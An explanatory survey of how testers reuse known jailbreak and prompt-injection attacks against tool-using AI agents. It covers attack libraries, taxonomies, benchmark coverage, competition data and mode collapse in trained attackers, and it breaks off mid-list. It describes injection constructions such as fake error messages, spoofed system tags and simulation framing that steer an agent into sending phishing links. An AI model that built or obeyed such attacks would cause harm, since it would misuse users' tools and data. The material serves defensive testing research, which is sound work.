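# Reuse of known jailbreak and prompt-injection patterns in red-teaming AI agents

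## What is reused when testers attack an AI agent with known patterns?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a code interpreter, and reading what they return. Red-teaming an agent means attacking one's own system, or a client's, to find its failures before others do. Testers usually start from an attack library, which is any stored collection of attack texts, methods or past successes, and try its contents on the new target.

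The practice of reusing known attacks comes from ordinary computer security. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* is a free testing tool whose developers liken it to nmap and Metasploit, which security teams use to scan networks and run known exploits. The comparison is loose because a known exploit will usually work on any unpatched copy of a program, while a language model can respond differently to the same text on two consecutive runs (garak collects five responses to each prompt by default). A stored text also contains only some parts of an attack on an agent.

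### How an agent runs, and where attacks get in

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The developer supplies standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user sets a task. The model writes text and, if it needs to, calls a tool. The tool's result, such as an email, a web page or a database record, is added to the model's context, the running text it reads before choosing its next action. The loop ends when the model produces a turn with no tool call. The paper treats the system prompt and the user's task as trusted and all tool results as untrusted. However, the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, and anything an attacker gets into a tool result stays in the context for every later step.

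*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a running example from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated tool-using agents. A user asks an agent to summarise an article that Bob has posted on Slack and to send the summary to Alice. The agent opens the article's web page, where an attacker has planted an instruction to send Alice a phishing link. If the agent's next action is to send the link, the attack has worked.

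In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an article it was asked to summarize, to divert it from the user's task. In a jailbreak, the user prompts a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. As He and colleagues explain, the two differ in who controls the input. The model can refuse a jailbreak because the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful. In an injection, the user is innocent and still wants the summary, so an agent that stops at the first suspicious sentence blocks the attack but leaves the task unfinished. It has to ignore the planted instructions and keep using the rest of the article. A test therefore needs separate checks for whether the attacker's goal was achieved and whether the agent completed the user's task.

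Jailbreaks and prompt injections only partly overlap. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers build injections, note that an injection doesn't have to involve a model's safety training. For example, one that makes a translation tool write code breaks only the application's own rules. A jailbreak can, however, be reused as an injection. In Microsoft's *Cross-domain Prompt Injection (XPIA) Workflow*, a demonstration of the company's testing toolkit PyRIT, the tester takes a stored chatbot jailbreak, fills in a harmless goal (getting the model to utter a phrase about space pirates) and uploads the result as a file for a summarising assistant to read. The assistant's reply contained the phrase. This shows that changing only how a jailbreak text is delivered can turn it into an injection, though one success doesn't measure how often this works.

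### The parts of one test

The Slack scenario separates into five parts. A payload, the exact text of one attack, settles only two of them.

| Part of the test | In the example | Does a stored payload fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Get a phishing link to Alice | Yes |
| Construction (how the text wins the agent over) | An order in the guise of an error message | Yes |
| Delivery (the route by which the text reaches the agent) | The article's web page | No |
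| User's task | Summarise the article and send it to Alice | No |
| Harmful consequence | Alice clicks a link from an account she trusts | No |

The distinction between goal, delivery and construction follows Damianakis and Psounis, although they use "payload" only for the words that state the attacker's request.

The result of an attack depends heavily on what the payload leaves open, including the agent's permissions and the user's task. The same planted sentence can do a great deal of damage if the agent that follows it has access to a company mailing list, but may do none if the agent can't send messages. The user's task determines whether the agent opens the page at all and how out of place the sentence looks when the agent reads it.

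How well an attack's construction works can also depend on the setting. AgentDojo's stock attack is written to look like a signed message from the user. Damianakis and Psounis tested it for *AutoPI* against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, and it succeeded in 10.4% of AgentDojo's scenarios. When they reused it unchanged on a second benchmark, IPI Arena, it succeeded in none of 41. The wording does not explain the whole drop, because in many IPI Arena scenarios the attack counts as successful only if the agent also hides it from the user.

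### Four levels of reuse

"Reusing an attack" can mean anything from pasting in the same words to applying a general lesson about where to look.

The most literal form of reuse is replaying the payloads themselves. Anthropic and Google do this in their model reports, using a fixed set of attacks from the public competition behind IPI Arena. Replay takes little effort and lets testers give two versions of an agent the same test. But it keeps the attacker's goal fixed, and that goal may make no sense for an agent with different tools.

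A template is a reusable attack text with a slot for the attacker's goal. AgentDojo's stock attack and the jailbreak in Microsoft's demonstration are both templates. A tester who fills one template with a hundred different goals gets a hundred payloads with the same construction.

A technique is a way of constructing an attack that many differently worded payloads can share. PIAtlas, the taxonomy in *SoK*, sorts injections into six classes by which aspect of the text the attacker manipulates, then divides the classes into 34 techniques and about 130 sub-techniques. One class, structural spoofing, covers text that imitates a more trusted source. One of its techniques is to counterfeit a tool's output, and one sub-technique of that is a fake status or error message. For *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis gave a language model the definition of each sub-technique, with one example, and had it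 write a new line for the scenario. In the Slack case, the model wrote a fake error notice whose "fallback" was to send Alice the link, and this worked on the seventh attempt. That line was nearly template reuse, because it closely followed the taxonomy's own example with the goal swapped in. Only about 3% of the lines from this procedure were that close to the example, so reusing a technique mostly produces new text.

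The most abstract thing testers can store is a lesson about how to find attacks. PIMiner, one of the automated attackers that Damianakis and Psounis compare with their own, practises on a training target, turns what worked into a library of strategies, and then applies that library unchanged to other targets. Another, Climbing the Hill, stores its lessons in the weights of an attacker model trained against increasingly robust targets. The agent probe in garak keeps lessons for less time. It looks for weaknesses in each of the target agent's tools, writes an attack, and revises it based on earlier failures, making up to five attempts per tool by default.

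An agent that has withstood a thousand old payloads may never have been tested against a newly worded attack that uses the same techniques. The description "tested against known attacks" is therefore incomplete unless the tester also states the level of reuse, such as specific payloads or general techniques.

### Where the stores come from and what testing tools ship

Most of the public material comes from benchmarks and competitions. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty such datasets into a corpus of more than 440,000 attack instructions. Some material also comes from real incidents, such as EchoLeak, a 2025 attack that their survey analyzes, in which an email could extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. 0DIN, which collects vulnerability reports on AI models, offers a live feed of more than 800 reports and 1,300 sample prompts, each with its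 severity and the models it affects. PyRIT users with an access key can load the feed directly.

A team's own past work is a further source, and PyRIT itself grew out of one. It began, Microsoft (2024) recounts, as a set of one-off scripts that the company's red team wrote from 2022 onwards, adding features as it met new systems. The toolkit now has interchangeable parts, which Microsoft compares to Lego bricks:

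- datasets, which hold prompts and goals;
- converters, which translate a prompt, rephrase it or turn it into a Word document;
- attacks, the procedures that send prompts over one turn or many;
- targets, the systems that receive them;
- scorers, which judge the response;
- memory, which keeps conversations and results for later use.

The stored material is mostly for chatbots. Microsoft's *Loading Built-in Datasets*, documentation from May 2026, lists 65 collections, and only one has a name that refers to threats against agents. Many of the others are lists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They record an attacker's goal but not how the attack is constructed or delivered. Constructions are stored separately, in a folder of jailbreak templates that Microsoft's *Contributing Datasets to PyRIT* invites outsiders to extend. Given these resources, it seems odd that the Cloud Security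 Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) lists the lack of an official curated library of attack patterns among PyRIT's limitations. The alliance probably meant a library organised by threats to agents, such as memory poisoning, and Microsoft's list contains little of that kind.

The alliance's other, more serious complaint is that PyRIT scores what the model writes and does not natively observe which tools an agent calls or how its internal state changes. In the Slack example, PyRIT could record the agent saying it had sent the link, but a tester would need extra instrumentation to check whether the link went out. Both documents predate PyRIT 1.0.0, which came out in July 2026 with techniques ported from garak, according to Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*.

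NVIDIA's garak has more than 190 probes, each a module that sends prompts designed to provoke one kind of failure, such as jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage or misinformation. Other modules can encode, paraphrase or translate the prompts before they reach the target. One probe is designed for agents, but it is off by default, possibly because it needs a second model to act as attacker. A tester who runs garak on an agent with the default settings therefore runs the other active probes but not that one.

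Newer toolkits are larger. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) presents a system with over 45 attacks, 450 prompt transformations and 130 scorers, and uses an AI agent to choose among them. The paper criticizes existing practice as "library-centered", meaning that testers adapt to whatever the library can do. In the paper's trial, one operator ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The trial concerned harmful and biased content, so it tested jailbreaks on a model, not injections against an agent with tools.

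### Success rates and technique coverage

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker achieves the goal. The two measures often share a name but can differ greatly. He et al. report the fraction of attacked runs in which the agent carried out the planted task. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis report the fraction of scenarios in which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds.

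If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply this to a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, a model from 2023. One method had 392 tries per request and the other had one, and their reported success rates were 89% and 31%. With 392 tries, an attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds on about 98% of requests. The model is long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any agent test that allows retries.

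Resending the same payload raises the chance of at least one success slightly less than it would if the attempts were fully independent. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports results for a very small model that obeyed the most effective kind of planted instruction about half the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once in more than 99% of cases, but resending a single prompt ten times did so in 93.6%.

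Papers differ even on what counts as an attempt. In *AutoPI*, an attempt is a full run of the agent. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), it is the single model turn that follows the planted text, and it succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

Technique coverage is the share of techniques in a fixed list that produced at least one successful attack. As an invented example, suppose two attackers each get ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and the list has ten techniques.

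| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, of 1,000 | 300 | 60 |
| Success rate per attempt | 30% | 6% |
| Scenarios broken, of 100 | 80 | 45 |
| Success rate per scenario | 80% | 45% |
| Techniques with a success, of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Technique coverage | 20% | 80% |

Both of Attacker A's success rates are much higher than Attacker B's. But if the developer blocks A's two techniques, A has none left, while at least six of B's still work.

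Damianakis and Psounis found a milder version of this split in practice. They gave each of two searches 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B. The search that kept reworking AgentDojo's stock template broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques. The search that went through the whole taxonomy and then reworked its failures broke 42.9% using 31 techniques.

Coverage figures also need care because they rise with the number of successes and depend on who wrote the list of techniques. Damianakis and Psounis created both the list and the attacker that scores highest on it. To guard against these problems, they labelled every attacker's successes from the text alone and compared equal numbers of them. With 98 successes each, their method averaged 22.9 techniques and the best rival 20.4, a much smaller lead than the 31 to 22 in the full results. A single success is also enough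 to count a technique as covered, so most of the techniques may rarely work even when the score is high.

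## What do existing attack collections contain, and what do they leave out?

Public attack collections are large, but most of their contents come from games in which people try to trick a chatbot. The templates in published benchmarks rely on a few constructions. Nearly all the templates give the model an order, about a third disguise where the text comes from, and very few hide or encode the order. In the LLMail-Inject competition, people attacking a defended email assistant used disguise and concealment far more often. It is less clear whether attackers would do the same against other kinds of agent.

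### What the 444,498 attacks are

Damianakis and Psounis built PICorpus by merging twenty datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026. The datasets contained 868,374 records, 49% of which were exact duplicates. Removing the duplicates left 444,498 distinct attack instructions.

Half of these (221,900) come from versions of Gandalf, Lakera's game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a secret. Another 148,514 come from LLMail-Inject, and 47,682 come from a 2024 contest that also involved extracting a secret from a chatbot. Together, these games and contests supply 94% of the corpus. The six datasets about tool-using agents supply 4,137 instructions, less than 1%, and 4,000 of those come from one benchmark, Agent Security Bench. AgentDojo contributes 46.

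The counts also overstate how varied the attacks are. Agent Security Bench's 2,000 templates combine five wrappers with 400 tool names. Other benchmarks also build many cases from a few texts. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMail-Inject*, their paper on the email competition, that BIPIA has about 35,000 test cases but only 50 underlying attack templates. WASP, a benchmark for web agents, has 84 cases and two templates.

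Some of the largest collections are missing. Damianakis and Psounis used only datasets whose licences allowed republication. Lakera keeps its full logs of more than 40 million Gandalf submissions private, and the organisers of Agent Red Teaming, another large contest, have not released its 1.8 million attempts.

### Six ways to build an injection

Each of the six classes in the PIAtlas taxonomy corresponds to one thing an attacker can change in a text while keeping the request the same. The table applies the classes to the earlier Slack example of the phishing link.

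| Class | What the attacker changes | In the Slack example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The article tells the agent to drop its task, or adds sending the link as an extra step |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | The order sits inside a fake system message or tool result |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can recognise the instruction | The order is in code, in another language or in scattered pieces |
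| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The text claims that Alice's manager has approved the link and needs it sent urgently |
| Scenario framing | The situation the agent thinks it is in | The text tells the agent that it is in a simulation and nothing it sends is real |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | The text dictates the reply and forbids the agent to ask for confirmation |

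One attack can belong to several classes. AgentDojo's stock attack adds a step to the user's task (instruction manipulation), wraps the message in a tag that marks it as a notice to the model (structural spoofing), and is written as if it came from the user (social engineering). The distinctions between classes are fairly fine. For example, a claim of authority is social engineering in ordinary prose but structural spoofing in a fake system tag.

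Damianakis and Psounis used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to label 8,663 templates, made up of all 4,663 from thirteen benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject. The model also quoted the words that justified each label. Damianakis then labelled 300 of the templates without seeing the model's choices, and the two agreed on 97.7% of the yes-or-no decisions about classes. They agreed less on the finer techniques, choosing exactly the same set for only 56% of templates. The class figures are therefore safer to use, although only one person checked them.

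### What the benchmarks test

The table gives the percentage of each source's templates that use each class. Like AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentDyn are benchmarks for agents with tools. BrowseSafe is a benchmark for browser agents.

| Source | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
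| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 99 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

Damianakis and Psounis count a class as covered if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. By that standard, AgentDojo and AgentDyn cover four classes, while InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench cover two. None of the four benchmarks has a template with scenario framing. Four is a generous count for AgentDojo, because its only obfuscation templates are three that pass the attacker's request as data for a tool. Only two sources cover all six classes with real injections, and both are small: Meta's CyberSecEval has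 154 templates, and a set from a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues has 20.

The pooled percentages in the row for all thirteen benchmarks depend heavily on the largest datasets, so they don't describe a typical benchmark. Agent Security Bench supplies 43% of the templates and contains no social engineering. Without that benchmark, the share of social engineering rises from 29% to about 52%, obfuscation rises from 5% to 9%, and structural spoofing falls slightly, to 32%. BrowseSafe supplies nearly nine in ten of the templates that use scenario framing.

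Two benchmarks can also use the same technique in very different words. Damianakis and Psounis grouped the templates by similarity, using a model told to focus on rhetorical strategy and ignore topic. Templates that used identical techniques but came from different benchmarks almost never landed in the same group. A tester who adds a second benchmark may therefore gain new wording even where the class percentages look the same.

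### How LLMail-Inject worked

LLMail-Inject produced adaptive attacks, which people revise after seeing how the target responds. Microsoft and its academic partners set up a simulated email assistant, and each participant wrote an email to plant in the user's inbox. The user then asked the assistant an innocent question. A participant won if the email reached the model, got past the defence and made the assistant send a particular message to a particular address.

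The competition had four levels. In the two easier ones, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails. In the other two, the user asked about a topic and the assistant searched the inbox, so the attacker also had to write an email that the search would find. The last level required the attacker to steal a profit forecast from another email.

The organisers combined each level with two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, and five defences:

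- spotlighting, which marks the email text and tells the model not to obey it;
- Prompt Shield, a classifier that looks for injections in the text;
- a second language model acting as a judge;
- TaskTracker, which looks inside the model for signs that it has drifted from its task;
- all of these at once.

Participants knew how the defences worked. After every submission they learned which stages they had passed, and they weren't penalised for failed attempts. However, they couldn't see the assistant's reply, its system prompt or the exact name of its email tool.

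The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions. A second phase that spring drew 90,916 more against stronger defences, which included a blocklist for paraphrases of earlier successful attacks. In all, 839 people submitted 208,095 distinct prompts.

Fewer than 1% of the main-phase submissions succeeded. About 180,000 reached the model undetected, but only 7,200 of those made it call the email tool, and 3,000 got both the address and the content right. Of the roughly 183,000 that a defence detected, 34,000 triggered the tool. The tool was triggered by 19% of the detected emails and 4% of the undetected ones, so wording that worked on the model also tended to be detected, which gave participants a strong reason to disguise what they wrote.

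### Why a 2% success rate matters

Damianakis and Psounis calculate that about 2% of the distinct submissions in PICorpus with a recorded outcome achieved their goal. The figure combines LLMail-Inject (1.4%) with the 2024 secret-extraction contest (4.9%). Because so few submissions worked, a collection of this kind is mainly a record of what people tried, and the percentage given for each attack class mainly reflects how often people tried it.

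A failed submission may still be useful, because the outcome depends on the defence it faced. In the main phase, defences caught about 21,400 emails that had made the model send the right message to the right address. These emails would have succeeded against the same assistant with no detector, so they are worth keeping for testing agents that lack one.

The low rate is also a poor measure of whether a determined team will succeed. At the level with the profit forecast, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini behind the text classifier eventually succeeded, and 17% did with all the defences on. Across the four levels, teams that beat the text classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, and those that beat the judge needed 506.

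### Does the contrast hold beyond email?

Damianakis and Psounis conclude from the last two rows of the table that adaptive attackers favour classes that benchmarks neglect. The adaptive attacks are also more elaborate, with about 77% of the LLMail-Inject templates combining three or more classes, compared with 24% of the benchmark templates.

The gap in obfuscation is the most robust difference between LLMail-Inject and the benchmarks. Correcting for labelling errors lowers the LLMail-Inject figure from 69% to 63%, and removing Agent Security Bench raises the benchmark figure only to 9%. The gap in social engineering is much less robust. The same two adjustments narrow it to 59% for LLMail-Inject against roughly 52% for the benchmarks, so most of the original gap came from Agent Security Bench, a large benchmark that doesn't use social engineering at all.

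It is harder to show that the defences caused the difference. Every level of LLMail-Inject had a defence, and Damianakis and Psounis pool all the levels, so there is no undefended group for comparison. The participants also attacked a single kind of target, nearly always with the same goal. The sample comes only from the main phase and over-represents emails that triggered the tool. In that phase, fake versions of the special markers that separate a user's words from the model's could still reach the model. The organisers began removing them in the second phase, so part of the 76% for structural spoofing may reflect a weakness that they later fixed.

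*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check from a second competition, the one behind IPI Arena, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios covered coding, computer use and other tools, and the organisers switched off external filters. Participants encoded or hid their text in about 9% of attempts, impersonated an authority or the user in 41%, and faked a system prompt in 30%.

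Spoofing and social engineering were common in both contests, but obfuscation was common in only one. A likely reason is that participants in IPI Arena had no filter to evade. Some of the drop from 69% to 9% may also come from differences in labeling. PIAtlas's obfuscation label covers rewording and instructions written as code or data, which the IPI Arena study's label does not clearly include.

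Dziemian and colleagues also measured how often each strategy succeeded, which PIAtlas does not. Fake reasoning steps, written to look like the model's own thoughts, had the highest success rate at 4.3%, although participants used them in only 5% of attempts. Claims of a valid reason appeared in 51% of attempts and succeeded 3.5% of the time. These differences are small, and a typical attempt combined about four strategies, but popularity was a poor guide to effectiveness. Benchmark percentages are an even poorer guide because they reflect only what dataset makers chose to write. The percentages from LLMail-Inject don't measure real-world danger either. Damianakis and Psounis found obfuscation in the main attack text of only one of thirteen publicly disclosed incidents.

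Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a heuristic and accept that merging social engineering with scenario framing would also make sense. AgentDojo would then cover four classes out of five instead of four out of six. Damianakis and Psounis also checked 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class, though they did the matching themselves.

Newer evidence exists, but little of it is public. Gray Swan, the company that runs IPI Arena, had repeated the contest through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks from the contest they describe. All 95 had worked on one open-weight model and failed to transfer to any closed one. They gave the full data to government institutes in the UK and the US. For now, anyone outside these organisations who wants to study large numbers of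 adaptive attacks on agents depends largely on LLMail-Inject, which targeted two models from 2024.

### Reading a benchmark's row

A benchmark's row in the table shows which weaknesses the benchmark would miss. Of the 36 AgentDojo templates, all give an instruction, 34 use structural spoofing, 32 use social engineering and 3 use obfuscation. None uses scenario framing or output coercion, so an agent that resists all 36 has not been tested against either technique.

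Suppose the agent will send a link to anyone once a web page convinces it that it is in a simulation, and the developer doesn't know about this weakness. No AgentDojo template creates that situation, so the agent will pass every time the developer repeats the test, with the same score as an agent without the weakness.

The test provides some evidence about obfuscation, but not much. If the agent obeys one in five obfuscated instructions, the chance that at least one of three independent templates exposes the problem is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The developer would need 14 such templates to raise the chance above 95%. The actual chance is probably below 49%, because AgentDojo's three templates use a similar trick and so are hardly independent. If the developer runs only the stock attack, the test covers one construction and no obfuscation.

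A zero in the row means the benchmark provides no evidence about whether the agent is vulnerable to that class of attack. The gap matters most when the defence depends on a model or filter recognising the attack. It matters less if the agent can only send messages to a fixed list of people and can't include links, because a phishing attack then fails however the attacker words it.

A good benchmark score can be misleading. Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist injections, had an attack success rate below 5% on AgentDojo but 32% when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed LLMail-Inject attacks on it. The two tests differ in their tasks and tools as well as in how the attacks are built, so the missing attack classes may explain only part of the gap.

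### Missing goals

Collections can also cover a narrow range of attacker goals. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks from 932 papers into a grid of four kinds of target and six kinds of defence that an attack might bypass. They found that three major benchmarks together cover six of the 24 cells. HarmBench, which tests whether models produce harmful content, covers four. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the other two, which are planted instructions that misuse tools and planted instructions that steal information.

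The benchmarks cover only six of the 24 cells, but those six hold about 80% of the attack types that Iyer and colleagues catalogued, and five cells contain no attack type from the papers. The benchmarks miss one entire row, attacks that disrupt a service, as do three others that Iyer and colleagues checked. An example is an instruction planted in a web page that sends an agent into an endless series of expensive tool calls. An agent could get a perfect score on all of these benchmarks and still be vulnerable to this attack.

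## How does a library of past attacks steer what testers try next?

An attack library shapes new attacks as well as replayed ones. Automated attackers use stored successes to write their next attempts, and people read old attacks before inventing new ones. Testers therefore tend to reuse methods that have worked, and each further success encourages more reuse. Researchers call it mode collapse when an attacker model keeps repeating a few methods in this way.

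Repeating what works is sensible if the aim is to break an agent once, but it is a poor way to find out how many different weaknesses the agent has. *ASPIRE* (2026), which presents an automated attacker for agents, compares a search that only exploited its earlier finds with one that only explored. As Damianakis and Psounis summarise the results, the exploiting search succeeded more often (45.5% versus 40.0%) but found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81.

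### Retrieving past successes

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, present an automated attacker for coding agents that looks up its own past successes before each new task. The tasks are jailbreaks, such as getting an agent to delete a protected file. After each success, RedCodeAgent saves the type of risk, a description of the task, a record of every step and a short reflection on what worked. When a new task arrives, it scores each saved entry:

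score = scenario similarity + description similarity − 0.02 × number of steps

A separate model measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1. The three entries with the highest scores go into the attacker model's prompt as examples.

Suppose the new task is to delete a system file, and the memory holds three entries. The numbers are invented.

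| Stored success | Scenario similarity | Description similarity | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deleted a log file by rewording the request | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2 | 1.80 − 0.04 = 1.76 |
| B: deleted a password file after trying several tools | 1.00 | 0.86 | 9 | 1.86 − 0.18 = 1.68 |
| C: opened a remote connection with unusual code | 0.40 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.75 − 0.06 = 0.69 |

B is the closest match, but A ranks higher because its record is shorter. C ranks last because it concerns a different kind of task, even if its trick would also work here. With only three entries in the library, all of them go into the attacker model's prompt. But if the model copies A's method and succeeds, RedCodeAgent saves another short success at deleting files. After two such successes, three entries like A will probably fill the prompt on the next deletion task, replacing B and C.

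RedCodeAgent saves nothing to memory from a task that ends in failure, although the attacker model has access to its failed attempts during the task. If a method works on one task and fails on nineteen others, the memory contains only the one success.

In practice, similarity matters much more than length. Guo and colleagues found that 91% of successful attacks took four steps or fewer, so the length penalty rarely separates two entries' scores by more than 0.06. Removing the penalty lengthened the average attack only from 3.60 to 3.76 steps, and making it fifty times larger shortened the average to 3.29.

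Removing RedCodeAgent's memory lowered its success rate by nine or ten percentage points on the two agents tested. However, starting with 36 hand-picked successes worked no better than starting with an empty memory, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the attacker can find effective strategies by itself. RedCodeAgent also found 82 weaknesses in one agent that all the comparison methods missed, so retrieval doesn't prevent new finds. The idea that retrieval narrows the search is an inference from the scoring rule. The experiments neither confirm nor refute it, because Guo and colleagues did not count how many different methods the attacker used with and without its memory.

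### How rewards crowd out other methods

Developers train some attacker models by reinforcement learning instead of giving them a library of past attacks. The model tries many attacks, and training adjusts its weights to make the rewarded ones more likely.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained an attacker called RL-Hammer this way. For each goal, the model writes eight attacks. An attack earns 1 if the target agent carries out the planted instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The training method then compares each attack with the rest of its group:

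advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Attacks with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a hypothetical example, the model splits its eight attempts evenly between two methods. Method A works half the time and method B a quarter of the time, so the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

| | Method A | Method B |
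|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4 | 4 |
| Successes | 2 | 1 |
| Advantage of each success | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Advantage of each failure | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Total | +1.03 | −1.03 |

Training pushes the model towards A and away from B, even though B is a real weakness in the target. For a rough estimate of the speed, suppose each round of training multiplies a method's share of attempts by its success rate and then rescales the shares to 100%. A's share rises from 50% to 67% after one round, 89% after three and 97% after five. At 97%, about four groups in five contain no attempt at B, so B gets no reward in those groups.

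Once A works every time, all eight attacks earn 1 and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't push the model away from A. As He and colleagues point out, this kind of reward is the same for repeating a known strategy as for discovering a new one.

RL-Hammer behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. Wen and colleagues report that it tended to converge on one attack pattern for all goals. In one run, it put the same polite sentences before and after each goal. They note that a tester could discard the attacker model and paste goals between those sentences, so the training had in effect produced a single template. A run with a different random starting point settled on a commanding tone instead. Several short runs may therefore reveal more methods than one long run.

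### Why paying for variety can fail

An obvious response is to give the attacker extra reward when its attacks differ from one another. Wen and colleagues tried this with several measures of similarity. The table gives results for three of them, with lower scores meaning more varied attacks. BLEU measures word overlap by counting shared words and phrases. Similarity of meaning is measured by comparing lists of numbers that represent the attacks, as in RedCodeAgent.

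| Extra reward for | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Similarity according to a language model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Low word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Different meaning | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| A language model's verdict | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |

Each reward greatly improved the score it was based on, and the attacks still worked. But Wen and colleagues read the attacks and found the same strategy behind them. The attacker had lowered word overlap by changing capital letters and swapping words. To vary the meaning, it opened each attack with a different irrelevant question, such as why people in ancient times wore socks to bed, and then made its usual request. The language model acting as judge rated these attacks as almost completely different, so even a measure meant to capture more than wording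 could miss a shared strategy.

The problem is older than RL-Hammer. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), from OpenAI, rewarded an attacker for differing from its earlier attempts. For indirect injections, this raised variety only to about the level of a model prompted with one example instead of trained. The paper also includes sample attacks for readers to judge, because variety is hard to measure.

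He and colleagues looked for the same problem at the level of strategies. They studied RL-Hammer and another trained attacker, PISmith, which gets a bonus for less predictable word choices. The bonus shrinks once the average reward passes a threshold, so PISmith has less incentive to explore once its attacks start working. The researchers used a language model to extract the strategies from each attacker's successes and collected them in a growing dictionary. At regular points in training, they scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks that imitate chat messages.

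If the attackers had kept discovering relevant strategies, their scores should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 against one small model and 0.35 against another. PISmith's stayed flat or gradually fell after the first two of nine intervals, although it went on to collect more than 7,000 successful attacks against one of the models. An attacker that He and colleagues rewarded for unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.60 and 0.77. The scores measure overlap with only one family of attacks, so an attacker could discover something unrelated without raising its score. Even so, the results make it unlikely that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept finding new methods as their successful attacks accumulated.

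### What happened with GPT-Red

OpenAI encountered mode collapse on a larger scale while developing GPT-Red, an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that in preliminary runs against a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Collapse was also more likely when the defender did not learn. This fits the arithmetic above, since such a defender never fixes the weakness the attacker has found.

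The collapse occurred in those early experiments, not in the finished GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained the final version against many defenders, which they found encourages an attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. In an early run against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had adapted to each. The evidence that the final model's attacks are varied is weaker, because it rests on OpenAI's own reading of them, not a count of techniques.

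### Examples in the prompt

A library can also steer an attacker by giving it examples to imitate. In *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), PIMiner, the strategy-mining attacker mentioned earlier, built its library by practising on scenarios from AgentDojo and IPI Arena against four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The library ended up with seven strategies, each stored in one or two files with a general recipe, the conditions in which the strategy works and examples of past successes.

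Two of the seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples. One presents the attacker's goal as a required step in an official procedure (50 examples), and the other inserts a fake message from the user (29 examples). The remaining five have one to eight examples each.

Several design choices favour strategies that are already in the library:

- For each new scenario, a language model called the router picks three strategies after reading their examples and conditions of use. Wang and colleagues instruct it to prefer an existing strategy whenever one plausibly fits, and to start from scratch only when none does.
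- The attacker model sees those strategies together with the exact text of recent successes in the same dataset, under a heading that asks it to "reuse what worked".
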